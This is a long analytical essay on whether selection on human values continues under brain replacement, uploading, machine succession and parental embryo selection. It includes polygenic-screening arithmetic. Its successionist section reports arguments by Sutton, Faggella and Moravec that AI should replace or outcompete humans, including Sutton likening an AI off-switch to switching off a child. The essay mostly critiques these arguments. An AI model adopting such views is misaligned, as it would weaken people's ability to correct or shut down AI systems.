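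In gradual replacement, artificial parts take over from brain tissue until little or none of it remains. Kurzweil points out that biology already does something similar. In a passage readers posted to Goodreads' *The Singularity Is Nearer Quotes*, he notes that neurons mostly last, but half of their mitochondria, which supply them with energy, are replaced in a month. Some proteins at the connections between neurons last a few days, and some filaments in a neuron's branches about forty seconds. He concludes that the brain replaces almost all of its material within a few months. Philosophers disagree about whether a person would survive artificial replacement.

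If the replacement preserves the person, it also preserves the differences between people. Suppose a woman is patient and her brother is impatient, partly because of their genes. Faithful artificial brains would leave each of them as patient as before. Their genes would still partly explain the difference, even though their brains no longer used genes. So the more faithful the replacement is, the less it supports step 4, unless people also edit themselves.

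Someone with an artificial brain could also still conceive a child, whose brain would grow from genes in the usual way. If most people replaced their brains after having children, biological selection would go on much as it does now, because it would act on the values people held while they were having children. If people instead replaced their brains in adolescence and then edited them freely, genes would have a smaller role. They would still shape childhood and influence which edits people chose, since people would have to make their first edits with the preferences they already had.

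### Full uploading

Uploading fits the argument best. An upload has no eggs or sperm, new uploads start as copies, and a copy inherits whatever edits its original has made. At first, uploads would still differ partly because the people they came from had different genes, so step 4 would be false. Biological selection among them would stop anyway, because uploads would not pass on genes. The argument could therefore go straight from step 2 to step 5.

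An upload could still be the parent of a biological child if someone had stored the original person's eggs or sperm. The original person may also survive the upload. In *Who am I + What am I*, Kurzweil observes that someone could scan and copy him while he slept, and that it would be hard to call the copy him, since he would still be there. A person scanned this way can wake up and have children as before. Uploading removes people from the biological population only if the scan destroys the brain or they choose to stop living as humans.

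Selection also continues among people who don't upload, and uploading could itself become a selection pressure. Suppose one in five carriers of some genetic variant upload before having children, compared with one in ten non-carriers, and families are otherwise the same size. A variant that half the population carries would fall to 47% in one generation and 24% in ten. If the variant made people more curious about new technology, the remaining humans would become less curious about it. Uploading could therefore speed up biological selection on values among the people who stay behind.

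Merging with machines would end biological selection on human values altogether only if practically everyone uploaded or stopped having children. Kurzweil expects life-extending technology to become cheap enough for almost everyone to afford, as mobile phones did. But some people would refuse it at any price, and if they had children who felt the same way, their descendants would make up the human population.

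### Koene's competitive argument

In *Embracing competitive developments*, Randal Koene (2011), a brain emulation researcher, assumes what he calls "Universal Darwinism", the view that competition and selection operate at every scale. He argues that to last in such a world, a thinking being needs a consistent reward system that makes it want to survive. Some humans have begun to modify their own reward systems, which Koene thinks is dangerous because a mind without a fixed purpose may become passive, kill itself or lose out to rivals that still want resources and survival. Human intelligence may be so finely balanced for its niche that most changes would endanger it.

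Koene nevertheless recommends that people escape a balance that suits gene survival on Earth and make their minds able to run on other hardware. He expects the intelligent beings that can adapt to many environments to dominate the largest regions. He also thinks people care more about the survival of the patterns of their minds than about sequences of DNA, even though competition among genes produced those minds. He considers whole brain emulation the most conservative approach, because it copies the brain's operations without redesigning them. Since an emulation gives access to every operation, people could then try small changes to their abilities and even their rewards, while making sure that they still wanted to survive. He was still pursuing the idea at a workshop in January 2025, where he noted in *From Structure to Self* (Koene, 2025) that researchers can now record from every neuron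 in some small animals.

Koene is probably right that few people value DNA as such. But a mother who hopes her children will outlive her wants the children themselves to live, rather than her DNA or the pattern of her own mind. Ordinary reproduction serves that wish well, and Koene's contrast between genes and patterns does not account for it.

According to The New Atlantis, it is hard to see any evolutionary justification for people helping to bring about their own extinction. The objection is correct about genes, because someone who uploads without having children passes none on, just as if they had died childless. It is weaker against Koene, whose criterion is the survival of patterns.

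Koene's argument depends on selection continuing after people upload. If it stopped, minds that had lost interest in survival would not be outcompeted, and there would be no competitive reason to become more adaptable. His position is consistent because he expects competition among patterns to continue after genes drop out. Martine Rothblatt, another advocate of merger, takes the same view in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), arguing that it makes no difference to natural selection whether successful self-replicators are "mammals, mosquitoes, messages or minds".

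Musk and Altman rely on a similar assumption when they urge people to keep pace with AI. People need to keep up only if they would lose something by falling behind, such as income, power or their lives. In that case, some merged people will keep up better than others, and if those people also leave more copies or descendants, the values that helped them will spread. The freedom to edit oneself does not remove this pressure. According to Koene, minds can choose new rewards, but those that choose badly die out, so some of the values people could choose may not last.

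## The view that machines will or should replace humans

Musk and Altman want people to merge with machines partly because they fear that machines will otherwise push people aside. Other writers expect this to happen anyway, and some of them hope it does. The prediction and the recommendation need different support, since a person could accept either one and reject the other.

### Moravec's genetic takeover

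In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec predicted that machines would become as complex as people within a century, and that this "artificial progeny" would replace the human race. He modeled this on a theory of the origin of life by the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who proposed that the first organisms were clay crystals. The website *The Origin of Life* describes how such organisms could have led to ones that use DNA. In this process, called genetic takeover, an organism carries two heritable materials for a while, and the newer one gradually takes over the functions of the older one until the organism no longer needs it.

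Moravec (1989), in *Human Culture*, called culture a takeover of the same kind, already underway. In *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991), he estimated that people already pass on far more information through culture than through DNA. He argued that culture has so far needed human brains to keep it going, but that a robot able to maintain, build and improve its own kind would remove that need and leave DNA "out of a job".

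One objection to Moravec's prediction is that culture can never become independent of genes. The blog post *An argument against the possibility of a memetic takeover* reports a paper that argues this from the Price equation. The argument has some force while people carry the culture, because a custom that leaves its followers childless will die out unless it keeps converting other people's children. But Moravec agrees that culture still depends on humans. He is predicting what happens once machines carry it, and facts about human populations don't rule that out.

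His timetable has fared less well. He expected robots with the brainpower of reptiles between 2000 and 2010, and listed cleaning bathrooms and cooking gourmet meals among their possible jobs. He predicted robots that learn like small mammals by 2020, ones perhaps as smart as monkeys by 2030, and ones that reason like people by 2040. Machine reasoning has arrived earlier than he predicted, but the household robots are late. This delay matters for the takeover because machines will still need people for physical work, such as repairing power stations, until they can do it themselves.

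Moravec expected the machines to be peaceful. In the 1991 paper, they move into space for its greater resources and pay for a nature preserve on Earth, where humans remain. Anyone bored there can have a robot surgeon replace their brain with software, layer by layer. By 1995 he had gone further, telling Wired that robots would do every job better than people by 2040 and that machine intelligence would eventually eliminate humans, though gently, according to Elon University's collection of old predictions.

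*The Silent Consensus*, a Harvard lecture that an OpenAI employee gave in late 2026, describes an economic route to a similar result. If AI systems can do almost everything a company does and human managers only slow them down, owners who insist on human managers lose business to owners who don't. People then give up control of the economy, even though nobody set out to remove them. The lecturer does not welcome this outcome, but thinks many people in the technology industry quietly expect it.

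### De Garis's war

Hugo de Garis forecasts a war mainly between groups of people, although Pearce counts him among those who expect machines to replace humans by force. De Garis told Vice that he rejects the scenario of humans fighting machines, because people would become alarmed before the machines got very smart.

In *The Artilect War*, de Garis calls the future machines "artilects", short for artificial intellects. He calculates that a handheld one could process information about 10^24 times as fast as a human brain. "Cosmists" want to build artilects and see this as something close to a religious duty. "Terrans" want to stop them, because artilects might come to see humans as pests. "Cyborgs" want to become artilects by adding parts to their own brains. In de Garis's scenario, the Terrans strike first because they know they will lose if they wait. The Cosmists are ready for them, and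 billions of people die in the war late in this century.

Altman hoped that merger would prevent a conflict, but de Garis thinks it would bring the war closer because Terrans would see little difference between an advanced cyborg and an artilect.

The evidence for the war is weak. De Garis gets his figure of billions by extrapolating from the death tolls of the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars, although no war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as World War II. He also expected a handheld device to store a trillion trillion bits by about 2020, but no such device exists. He has better evidence that people disagree about building artilects. When he asked audiences whether humanity should build them despite the risk of extinction, they usually split between 40/60 and 60/40, and he described himself as torn too.

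### The successionists

People who want machines to replace humans are often called successionists. As Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* explains, they want something else to take over. Philosophical pessimists, by contrast, would like humans to die out and leave nobody behind.

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argues both that machines will succeed humans and that they should. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons for thinking succession is inevitable: no government or organization speaks for all of humanity, researchers will work out how intelligence functions, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He said the successors could be AIs or augmented humans.

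Sutton's first reason for thinking succession inevitable is that the world lacks what Bostrom calls a singleton, and he would like it to stay that way. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), he told an audience in Singapore that many calls for AI safety are really calls for centralized control, which people should resist. His case for inevitability therefore rests partly on a political arrangement that he recommends.

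Sutton thinks people should be proud of the change. He sees it as one of the great stages of the universe, after stars, planets and life. He says in *The future of AI* (Sutton, 2026) that people should embrace it with courage and a sense of adventure. He also compares AIs to children. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, which excerpts a Wall Street Journal essay, quotes him asking whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing.

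Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, is more selective about which AI should succeed humanity. On his podcast *The Trajectory*, he asks guests, including Sutton, what would make an AI a "worthy successor" to humanity. In September 2025 he held a symposium on the question at the New York Academy of Sciences. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Faggella told them that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He said humanity carries it now, like a torch, but AI might carry it much further and have kinds of experience people cannot imagine. A researcher from a large AI company told Vox's reporter that he would not mind if no humans survived, because AIs have learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on.

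### The argument from moral value

The main successionist argument goes roughly like this:

1. What makes a being matter morally is a property such as consciousness or intelligence, whatever its species.
2. Machines could have far more of this property than humans.
3. So a future of machines could be far more valuable than a future of humans, and to prefer humans just because they are human is a prejudice.
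4. So people should let machines take over, even if humans die out.

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Musk of prejudice in 2015, calling him a "speciesist" for objecting to a takeover by digital minds.

Many people who reject the conclusion accept the first premise. Bostrom holds that it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon. The step from 3 to 4 is much weaker. If conscious machines would be valuable, that is a reason to create some, but not to get rid of anybody. A successionist could reply that humans use resources from which machines would produce more value. But in Moravec's picture the machines have the rest of the universe, so they would lose almost nothing by leaving people the Earth. This seems a sufficient answer to anyone who welcomes human extinction, though it does not settle who should be in control.

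Faggella and Sutton also seem to value different things under the first premise. Faggella cares about consciousness, while Sutton talks mostly about intelligence, and a machine could have one without the other. Bostrom imagines a rich society full of structures smarter and more intricate than anything that exists today, but with nobody conscious to enjoy the wealth. He compares these structures to corporations, which people value only for what they do for human beings.

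*Should The Future Be Human?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, treats consciousness as one of several conditions for accepting AIs as successors. It notes that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, and that existing AIs have nothing like them. A second condition is that there should be many distinct individuals, though a million copies of one model might be more like a hive mind than a nation. The essay also lists art, science, philosophy and curiosity as conditions. A machine with almost any goal would have a reason to study physics, but not necessarily to make music.

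Faggella can accept all this, because an unconscious machine would fail to carry on what he values and so would not be a worthy successor. His view then depends on someone being able to tell whether a machine is conscious before a handover that may be irreversible. Sutton's four steps include no such check, and if the most intelligent beings gain power, they gain it whether or not they are conscious.

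### Winning and deserving to win

Successionists often describe the change as the next step in evolution. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* recounts Page's claim that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Even if the step is natural, it might not be desirable. Bostrom gives the example of a plague that kills every mammal. The germs would have proved fitter, but nobody would think the outcome good for that reason.

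The long record of progress from dust to stars to minds is also weak evidence that progress will continue. Suppose that on 99.9% of the planets where life starts, it dies out before intelligent observers evolve. Observers on the remaining planets will still see an unbroken rise in their own past, because the other planets have no observers. Bostrom concludes that the record would look the same whether or not progress was likely. He adds that even if progress up to now was nearly inevitable, it need not continue.

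Successionists can say that intelligence or consciousness is good in itself and also happens to win, without claiming that winning makes it good. This position is consistent, but it depends entirely on whether intelligence or consciousness is good, and the evolutionary story adds no support. Sutton sometimes seems to want the story to support the case too. According to the Wall Street Journal essay, he asks why AI should not be more powerful than people if it becomes smarter than they are. The plague is a fair answer to that, since being able to take power is no reason to have it.

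### The claims of people alive now

Another objection is that machines should not replace humans even if they might be better. *Why I am not a successionist* favors a future in which our actual descendants slowly settle other planets, even if an AI successor would produce more total value. Similarly, a parent would not swap a child for a more gifted one. *Alignment and succession* describes a forest that advanced technology might create, with climbable trees, glowing mushrooms, no ticks, and bears that never attack people. Its author would love such a forest but would not want it to replace other forests.

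Successionists reply that this preference is hard to hold consistently. Someone who is glad that apes evolved into humans, they argue, has little reason to object to a simulation that runs the same kind of process faster. One answer is that people alive now can be asked whether they agree to the change, whereas no ape had to agree to human evolution.

In the interview with Patel, Sutton replied that most people have never had much control over nuclear weapons or governments, so they have less of it to lose than they suppose. He thought the present state of the world was pretty bad, and he warned against feeling entitled to run the future because humans were here first. Patel answered that Russians in the 1900s had good reason to want change, but should have asked what kind before they supported it. He also used the comparison with children against Sutton, since parents do try to give their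 children decent values. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone agrees on, but then said that change should be voluntary and that nobody should impose it.

That is a large concession. If de Garis's audiences are any guide, something like half of humanity would refuse, but a succession that happens because the more intelligent gain power would happen without their agreement.

*Why We Shouldn’t Want to Be the Pets of Super-intelligent Machines* (Meckien, 2024) summarizes a talk in which the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that even friendly superintelligence would be a disaster. Sparrow relies on Philip Pettit's account of freedom, which holds that a person is unfree if someone else could interfere with them at will, even if that rarely happens. People on Moravec's preserve might live well, but only as long as the machines chose to support them.

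*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that successionism spreads partly because it relieves the tension felt by people who build AI and also think it dangerous. It lets them see themselves as heroes on the right side of history. This explanation may be right, but successionism could still be correct even if people find it comforting.

### Selection after replacement

If machines replace humans completely, biological selection on human values ends because no human population remains for it to act on. Mean fitness is then zero, so the Price equation, which divides by mean fitness, is undefined. DNA stored in a library would not restart selection unless somebody used it to make people.

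People on Moravec's preserve, however, still have children, and selection on their values continues even if machines own nearly everything in the universe.

Gentle elimination would face the same obstacle as uploading, because the few who refused could repopulate the Earth. Suppose machines make life so pleasant that 99% of people stop having children, while the other 1% have four per couple and pass on the wish for large families. Of eight billion people, 80 million would become parents, and each generation of their descendants would be twice as large as the last. After seven generations, or about 175 years, there would be more than eight billion people again, and nearly all would want large families.

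People who predict that machines will replace humans disagree about whether selection would act on the machines. Moravec expects machines to go on evolving, and thinks any mind that wants to be immortal must keep adapting. De Garis thinks artilects would be too complex to design by hand, so engineers would breed them with genetic algorithms, which repeatedly vary designs and keep the best. Sutton, by contrast, says AIs may not replicate at all, because they will design other AIs. He describes plants, animals and people as replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work.

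Design would not necessarily stop selection. Suppose half of all AI designers value expansion and build three successors each, while the rest build one. No successor is a copy, but 80% share their designer's view on expansion. After one generation, 65% of the AIs value expansion, and the share settles at about 74%. The share would stay at 50% if all designers built the same number, or if each successor were equally likely to hold either view.

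Neither seems likely in the future Sutton hopes for. He wants many independent agents with no central authority over them, and he expects the more intelligent ones to gain more resources. If they use those resources to build successors like themselves, selection will favor whatever values helped them get ahead, as the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks expects of competing AI systems. Human values might be among them at first, if the machines share our goals as Moravec thought they would, but nothing would protect those values if others led to more successors.

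## The view that biological descendants will go on evolving by parental choice

Pearce expects a co-evolution in which the minds that surpass ours are our biological descendants, whose parents choose their genes. He set out the idea in *The Reproductive Revolution* (2008), a talk in Zagreb, and extended it in *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012). If he is right, selection on human values will get stronger over the coming centuries.

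The talk was partly a reply to the geneticist Steve Jones, who thought human evolution had more or less stopped. Jones pointed out that half of all children once died before 20, while 98% in Western countries now live to 21, so early death hardly selects among genes any more. Differences in family size still do, but Pearce thinks parents will exert a much stronger selection pressure by choosing genes for their expected effects.

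### From cheap sequencing to happier children

Pearce begins with the cost of sequencing one person's genome, which fell from about $200,000 in December 2008 to about $1,000 by 2015. He expects it to keep falling until almost anyone can afford it, as happened with mobile phones, and he expects that, with software, parents won't need to learn genetics. Parents could then screen their embryos and, later, edit them.

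Pearce doubts that many parents would deliberately choose a gene variant that made their child 5% more likely to be anxious. When he informally asked people how happy by temperament they would want a child to be, on a scale of ten, most said 8 or 9 and a surprising number said 10. Happy children, he adds, are also more fun to raise and more likely to succeed, so ambitious parents would make the same choice as kind ones. He expects that as average happiness rises, moods now considered normal will start to look like illnesses, and the next parents will aim higher. He also expects parents to select for intelligence and empathy, the latter perhaps by making the system for oxytocin, a hormone linked to trust, more active. He predicts that in a thousand years people's worst moments will feel better than the best moments of people today.

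Some of the genetics in the talk is outdated. Pearce's main example was a gene that helps transport serotonin. He reported that people with two short copies had an 80% chance of depression after three or more bad events in five years, against 30% for people with the long version. Much larger studies have since failed to find this effect. Many variants influence mood, each very slightly, so parents can't get a cheerful child by picking one gene. They would have to use a polygenic score, which adds up the effects of many variants to partly predict a trait.

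Pearce himself says that people could raise their usual level of mood and keep most of their existing preferences, so becoming happier need not change their values much. Greater empathy would change them, because a more empathetic person cares more about other people for their own sake. Much of the effect on values therefore depends on whether parents would choose empathy, and that part of the prediction has the least evidence.

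Whether parental choice is a form of selection depends on whether we count parents or embryos. Suppose every couple has two children, each picked from ten embryos. If we count parents, they all have the same fitness, and the resulting change appears only in the transmission term of the Price equation. If we count embryos, only one in ten survives, which is very strong selection. Pearce's term "selection pressure" fits the embryo count. Editing isn't selection on either count, because it puts a gene into an embryo instead of picking an embryo that already has it. *Q&A: Life, synthetic biology and risk* describes such a change as a partial escape from Darwinian evolution, which doesn't include mutations chosen in advance.

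### What natural selection cannot reach

In *Breaking Evolution's Chains*, Powell and Buchanan (2011) argue that deliberate genetic change can achieve things that ordinary evolution cannot. They argue against the idea that nature is like a master engineer whose work people can only spoil. The New Atlantis quotes Buchanan as saying that his opponents see a human being as "a delicately balanced, harmonious whole".

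Locke (2020) reports in *The Promise of CRISPR for Human Germline Editing* that Powell and Buchanan list a dozen deficiencies of the evolutionary process. One is that it has produced many poor designs. Another is that it favors survival, whether or not survival comes with anything people have reason to want. A tendency to jealousy or chronic worry could spread because it helped people reproduce, even if it made them miserable.

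Natural selection also lacks foresight. *Peaks and Valleys*, a book chapter on adaptation, compares fitness to height in a landscape. Selection pushes a population uphill. Once the population reaches the top of a small hill, it stays there even if a higher one is nearby, because every route to the higher hill first goes down.

Suppose two mutations together would protect people from despair and help them raise families, but either one alone makes them slightly less likely to have children. Selection removes each mutation as it appears. If each arises in one birth in 100 million, both arise together in one birth in 10 quadrillion, or about once every 77 million years at roughly 130 million births a year. The combination can appear sooner, since a carrier of one mutation may have a child with a carrier of the other before selection has removed either. But someone editing an embryo could make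 both changes at once. Pearce makes the same point when he says that intelligent agents can leap across gaps in the fitness landscape.

Powell and Buchanan add the moral argument that ordinary evolution destroys life and causes suffering on a massive scale. They still accept that genetic engineers need rules of caution. In the journal version of the paper, they want to base those rules on how genes affect a person's development rather than on what a trait originally evolved to do.

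Caution seems warranted because one genetic edit can have several effects. Pearce describes an experiment in which researchers gave mice extra copies of a gene for a brain receptor. The mice learned better but also became more sensitive to pain. He suggests that a person with the same edit could add a second one to dull the pain. The roboticist Illah Nourbakhsh argues in a reply printed with Pearce's essay that such corrections would never end. He recalls that engineers in the 1980s tried to build robots in layers, and each new layer disrupted the ones below it. By the fourth, the side effects had overwhelmed the project. This is a serious objection to rewriting human nature from scratch, but a weaker one to making a few well-understood edits.

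Powell and Buchanan's argument supports gene editing much better than it supports embryo selection. Parents who choose among embryos can aim at happiness instead of survival, but they are limited to combinations of genes they already carry, plus a few new mutations. They cannot move to a very different set of genes in one step.

### The arithmetic of choosing an embryo

How far embryo selection moves a trait depends on the number of embryos and the accuracy of the score:

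expected gain = E(n) × √(R² / 2)

The gain is the expected difference, in standard deviations of the trait, between the highest-scoring embryo and an average embryo from the same couple. A standard deviation measures how widely people differ, and for IQ it is 15 points.

E(n) is how far the best of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is 0 for one draw, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. R² is the share of the differences in the trait that the score explains across the population. If R² is 5%, the scores of unrelated people have a standard deviation of √0.05, or 0.22, on the scale of the trait. Dividing by 2 allows for the embryos being siblings, since only about half of the genetic variation in a population lies within families.

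With ten embryos and a score that explains 5% of the variance in a trait, the gain is 1.54 × √0.025, or 0.24 standard deviations. For IQ, that would be 3.6 points. The table gives IQ gains for other cases.

| Embryos | Score explains 5% | Score explains 19% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 11.6 |

Each extra embryo adds less to the gain from selection than the one before, and going from ten embryos to a hundred raises the gain by only 63%. Better polygenic scores help more, but the gain grows only with the square root of the variance in the trait that a score explains, so a score must explain four times as much variance to double the gain.

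The formula also applies only if parents always take the top embryo. *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy* found that parents who only exclude embryos with very high risk scores reduce disease risk very little, while those who take the lowest-risk embryo can reduce it substantially. The same holds for other traits. A couple who discard the worst of ten embryos and pick at random from the other nine gain 0.03 standard deviations, compared with 0.24 if they take the top one. If most parents only want to avoid misery, as seems likely at first, the change Pearce predicts will be slow.

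Some embryos also fail to become babies. *PEStimate*, which describes a tool for predicting the results of screening, accounts for this and finds that earlier work overestimated the benefits. If each embryo has a 40% chance of becoming a baby, and the parents work down their list until one does, the expected gain from ten embryos falls from 0.24 to 0.15.

Uptake matters even more. The population average rises by the gain per child multiplied by the share of children whose parents used the score. If all parents used it and the gain stayed at 0.24 standard deviations, the average would rise by one standard deviation in about four generations. In the United States, IVF accounts for around 3% of births. If a third of those parents used a score, 1% of children would gain 0.24, and the average would rise by 0.0024 per generation. At that rate, a rise of one standard deviation would take about 10,000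 years. Pearce's argument works only if nearly everyone takes part, or if the changes per child are much larger than embryo selection can provide.

### Scores and rules in 2026

Companies already sell these choices. Nucleus Genomics says it can screen embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predict height, body mass index, hair color, eye color and intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* (2026). A competitor, Herasight, screens for health risks, height, longevity and IQ, as Stein (2026) reports in *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits*.

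In September 2026 Nucleus announced a new intelligence score for embryos, described in Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026). The company expects a gap of 14.3 IQ points between the highest and lowest of ten embryos, so choosing the top one instead of an average one would add about 7. A 2019 study in *Cell* put the gain from ten embryos at about 3 points. Nucleus says its score explains about 19% of the differences in cognitive ability between siblings. The formula for the expected gain gives 7.1 points from that figure, so the dispute is about whether the 19% is accurate. The company tested the score on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry, using a short reasoning test, and adjusted the result upward because the test is unreliable. An advertising watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it can accurately tell which embryo will be the smartest, and Nucleus said it would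 appeal.

Testing on siblings is at least the right method. *Gattaca as a lens on contemporary genetics* explains that a score can predict well across a population partly because people with certain genes also tend to grow up in certain surroundings. Siblings share much of their surroundings, so this part of the prediction may fail when parents compare their own embryos. If a score's R² falls from 5% to 2.5% for this reason, the gain from ten embryos falls from 0.24 to 0.17. Surroundings also change over time, so a score fitted to today's adults may not work for children growing up in the 2040s. *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* adds that scores work best for people who resemble the participants in the original studies. People without European ancestry often don't resemble those participants, according to Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable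 traits*.

Doctors' organizations mostly oppose polygenic embryo screening. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine called it unproven and said clinics should not use it yet. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, describes scientists as divided. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, a study of breast cancer scores, found that differences between embryos were usually modest. Choosing by score rather than ordinary embryo quality typically changed the chosen embryo's score ranking by only 10 to 12 points.

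American companies can sell polygenic scores for embryos, and Live Science calls the technology dangerously underregulated. British law lets clinics test embryos for serious inherited conditions but not choose among them by polygenic score. Those limits are under discussion. Ilic (2026), in *Embryo testing*, asks where to draw the line now that clinics can learn more about an embryo than is medically useful.

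Editing embryos faces more resistance. Locke cites a comparison of 61 ethics statements from governments, societies and other organizations, in which more than half ruled out heritable editing and another 11% ruled it out for now. The scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of edited twins in November 2018, to widespread shock.

### Evolved parents choosing children

Parents would choose with preferences that evolution gave them. Pearce concedes that they may want exaggerated versions of whatever was adaptive for their ancestors. Past selection would then keep shaping values through the parents' preferences, even if births and deaths no longer selected among genes.

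The market for embryo screening so far suggests that parents want children who will outcompete others. Steve Hsu, a co-founder of the screening company Genomic Prediction, told an interviewer that people would be interested in a test that tripled a child's chance of getting into MIT. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, accuses such companies of pressing parents to help their children compete from the start of life. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* lists psychiatric conditions, educational attainment, height and skin tone among the things people can screen for. Screening against depression is close to what Pearce predicted. These companies do not advertise screening for empathy, which may be hard to sell.

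Pearce himself warns that people with more oxytocin would be easy to exploit, and that the hormone can make people more hostile to outsiders. Suppose every parent would like to live in a world of kind people, but a tough child does slightly better than a kind one whatever other people are like. Each couple then has a reason to choose a tough child, and together they produce a world none of them wanted. Many parents care more about their child's character than about success and would choose differently. But Pearce's argument depends on kindness being the usual choice, and his polls covered only happiness.

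Selection now favors people who want very large families, but few parents would ask for that trait in a child. They would ask for health, talent and a happy marriage, so parental choice could preserve old human wants long after they had stopped helping anyone reproduce.

Over many generations, however, natural selection would also act on parents' tastes in children, because parents with some tastes would have more grandchildren than others. Suppose half of all couples design children who like big families and have 2.2 children per couple, while the rest design children who have 1.8. If each group passes on its taste in children and marries within itself, the first group will make up 88% of the population after ten generations.

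### Unplanned births and a full planet

Most people will probably go on conceiving children through sex. Teenagers will get pregnant by accident, and billions of adults may refuse genetic planning for religious or moral reasons, or out of habit. Pearce calls this a powerful objection, but he answers that ordinary reproduction cannot last for more than a few generations after medicine ends ageing.

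He reasons that almost everybody will take treatments that keep them young. Deaths will then fall, the population will grow until the Earth can support no more, and reproduction will have to become rare and tightly controlled. Creating a new person will be a momentous event, and by then people will be very happy and intelligent, so they are unlikely to create someone with the old genes for misery and decline. He rules out uploading as a way around the population limit because he doubts that digital minds could be conscious, and he expects interstellar travel to come too late.

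Pearce says the argument works whether the Earth can hold 15 billion people or 150 billion. The timing depends heavily on the number. If nobody died and births stayed at 130 million a year, the population would grow from 8 billion to 15 billion in a little over 50 years but would take about 1,100 years to reach 150 billion. Both would take longer if people had fewer children. Dozens of generations of unplanned births would occur before the population reached 150 billion.

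Limiting the number of births also would not require parents to choose their children's genes, since a couple with permission to have one child could still conceive it in the ordinary way. Pearce relies on such couples already being superhappy and superintelligent, but the first people to stop ageing would mostly have been conceived without genetic planning, and many of them would have refused to use it. They would also live for a very long time and could vote. Pearce can fairly claim that people who have waited a century for permission to have a child will take more care over conceiving it than teenagers do.

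The bigger difficulty is that ending ageing, the step that makes planned births universal, would also slow the change he predicts by making births rare. Suppose people stay young but 1 in 2,000 still die each year from accidents and other causes, roughly the risk for young adults in rich countries. A stable population of 15 billion would then have 7.5 million births a year, and only 5% of people would be replaced in a century. Even if every new child were one standard deviation happier than the existing average, that average would rise by just 0.05 standard deviations. Universal embryo selection in a population that still aged would raise it by nearly 1 standard deviation in the same time.

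Pearce seems to see this in the 2012 essay, where he says it is unclear how far human generations will persist once people stop ageing. He puts more weight there on adults editing their own genes, and expects change through births alone to take hundreds or perhaps thousands of years. If adults do most of the editing, his view is closer to Kurzweil's, with gene therapy in place of implants.

Pearce also admits that control over reproduction would have to be strict. If most people gave up having children, any inherited tendency to cheat would spread quickly. He considers editing the wish for children itself, but a tendency to avoid the edit would spread for the same reason. He concludes that states would have to interfere more and more in reproduction, perhaps with long-acting contraception for everyone from an early age.

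### Positional traits, uniformity and coercion

Some choices would cancel out. In Pearce's example, if most parents choose taller children, nobody gains an advantage, and very tall people have more health problems. Economists call such advantages positional, because they depend on having more than others. Intelligence is partly positional, since a place at MIT goes to one applicant at the expense of another, but a cleverer population might also cure more diseases. Happiness is hardly positional, which is why Pearce regards it as the best thing to choose, but parents may not put it first. Selection for a positional trait can go on indefinitely, because parents in each generation have the same reason to want their children to get ahead of others.

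If parents have similar ideals, their choices might also make people more alike. Pearce worries that even unprejudiced parents might avoid variants that make a child more likely to be gay, to protect the child from other people's prejudice, although gay couples might choose them. He has similar doubts about removing variants linked to bipolar disorder and autism, because those variants may also contribute to creative and scientific work.

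Powell (2010), in *The Evolutionary Biological Implications of Human Genetic Engineering*, thinks people exaggerate the biological danger. Critics compare engineered humans to the potatoes of 1840s Ireland, which were clones of one variety and died of one disease. Powell replies that screening cannot produce such uniformity, because mutation and the shuffling of genes continue as before. If every couple chose the best of ten embryos using a genetic score that explains 5% of the variance in a trait, that variance would shrink by less than 2% in a generation, which supports his reply. Powell argues that even engineering would have a negligible effect on genetic diversity.

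Genetic diversity may not preserve a diversity of values. Many different combinations of genes can produce the same temperament, so people could remain genetically diverse while their personalities converged. However, *Great minds think different* points out that there is no reason to think the present mix of personalities is the best one, since natural selection did not select for the common good. It also argues that parents are more likely than chance to promote their children's well-being.

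Pearce thinks a return to coercive eugenics is possible but unlikely, partly because the internet makes dictatorship harder. That hope was common in 2008, but it looks weak now that several governments censor the internet effectively. His view that coercion is unlikely also fits badly with his population argument, in which the state controls who may have a child. Officials could easily use that power to favor couples who accepted an approved set of genes. The officials' preferences would then become the selection pressure, and parents would have little choice left.

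## The view that competition would go on selecting values among copied minds

Parents who choose their children's genes can change values only as fast as people reproduce. Minds that run as software could copy themselves far faster, and some writers expect competition among the copies to reshape values more quickly than biological evolution ever has. On this view, merger might end biological selection, but a stronger form of selection would replace it.

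### Why present values may be temporary

Bostrom calls present human nature an "evolutionary disequilibrium", meaning that people's wants suit surroundings that no longer exist. This is why couples in rich countries often have far fewer children than they could support. He expects selection would close the gap if technology and society stood still. People might come to want descendants for their own sake, or feel an instinctive aversion to birth control. A culture that promotes large families might also take over before genes had time to respond.

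Human biology has limited how fast populations grow. A couple can have about one child a year, and the child takes about fifteen years to mature. Economies have meanwhile grown faster than populations, which is why average incomes have risen. Uploading would remove this biological limit. If a government promised every upload a minimum income and let them all copy themselves freely, it would soon go bankrupt, however fast its economy grew. Settling space would not help for long, because even if colonists left in every direction at the speed of light, their resources would grow only as a power of time, while an unchecked population grows exponentially. Bostrom concludes that, unless society limited copying, average income would fall until uploads could rarely afford to copy themselves.

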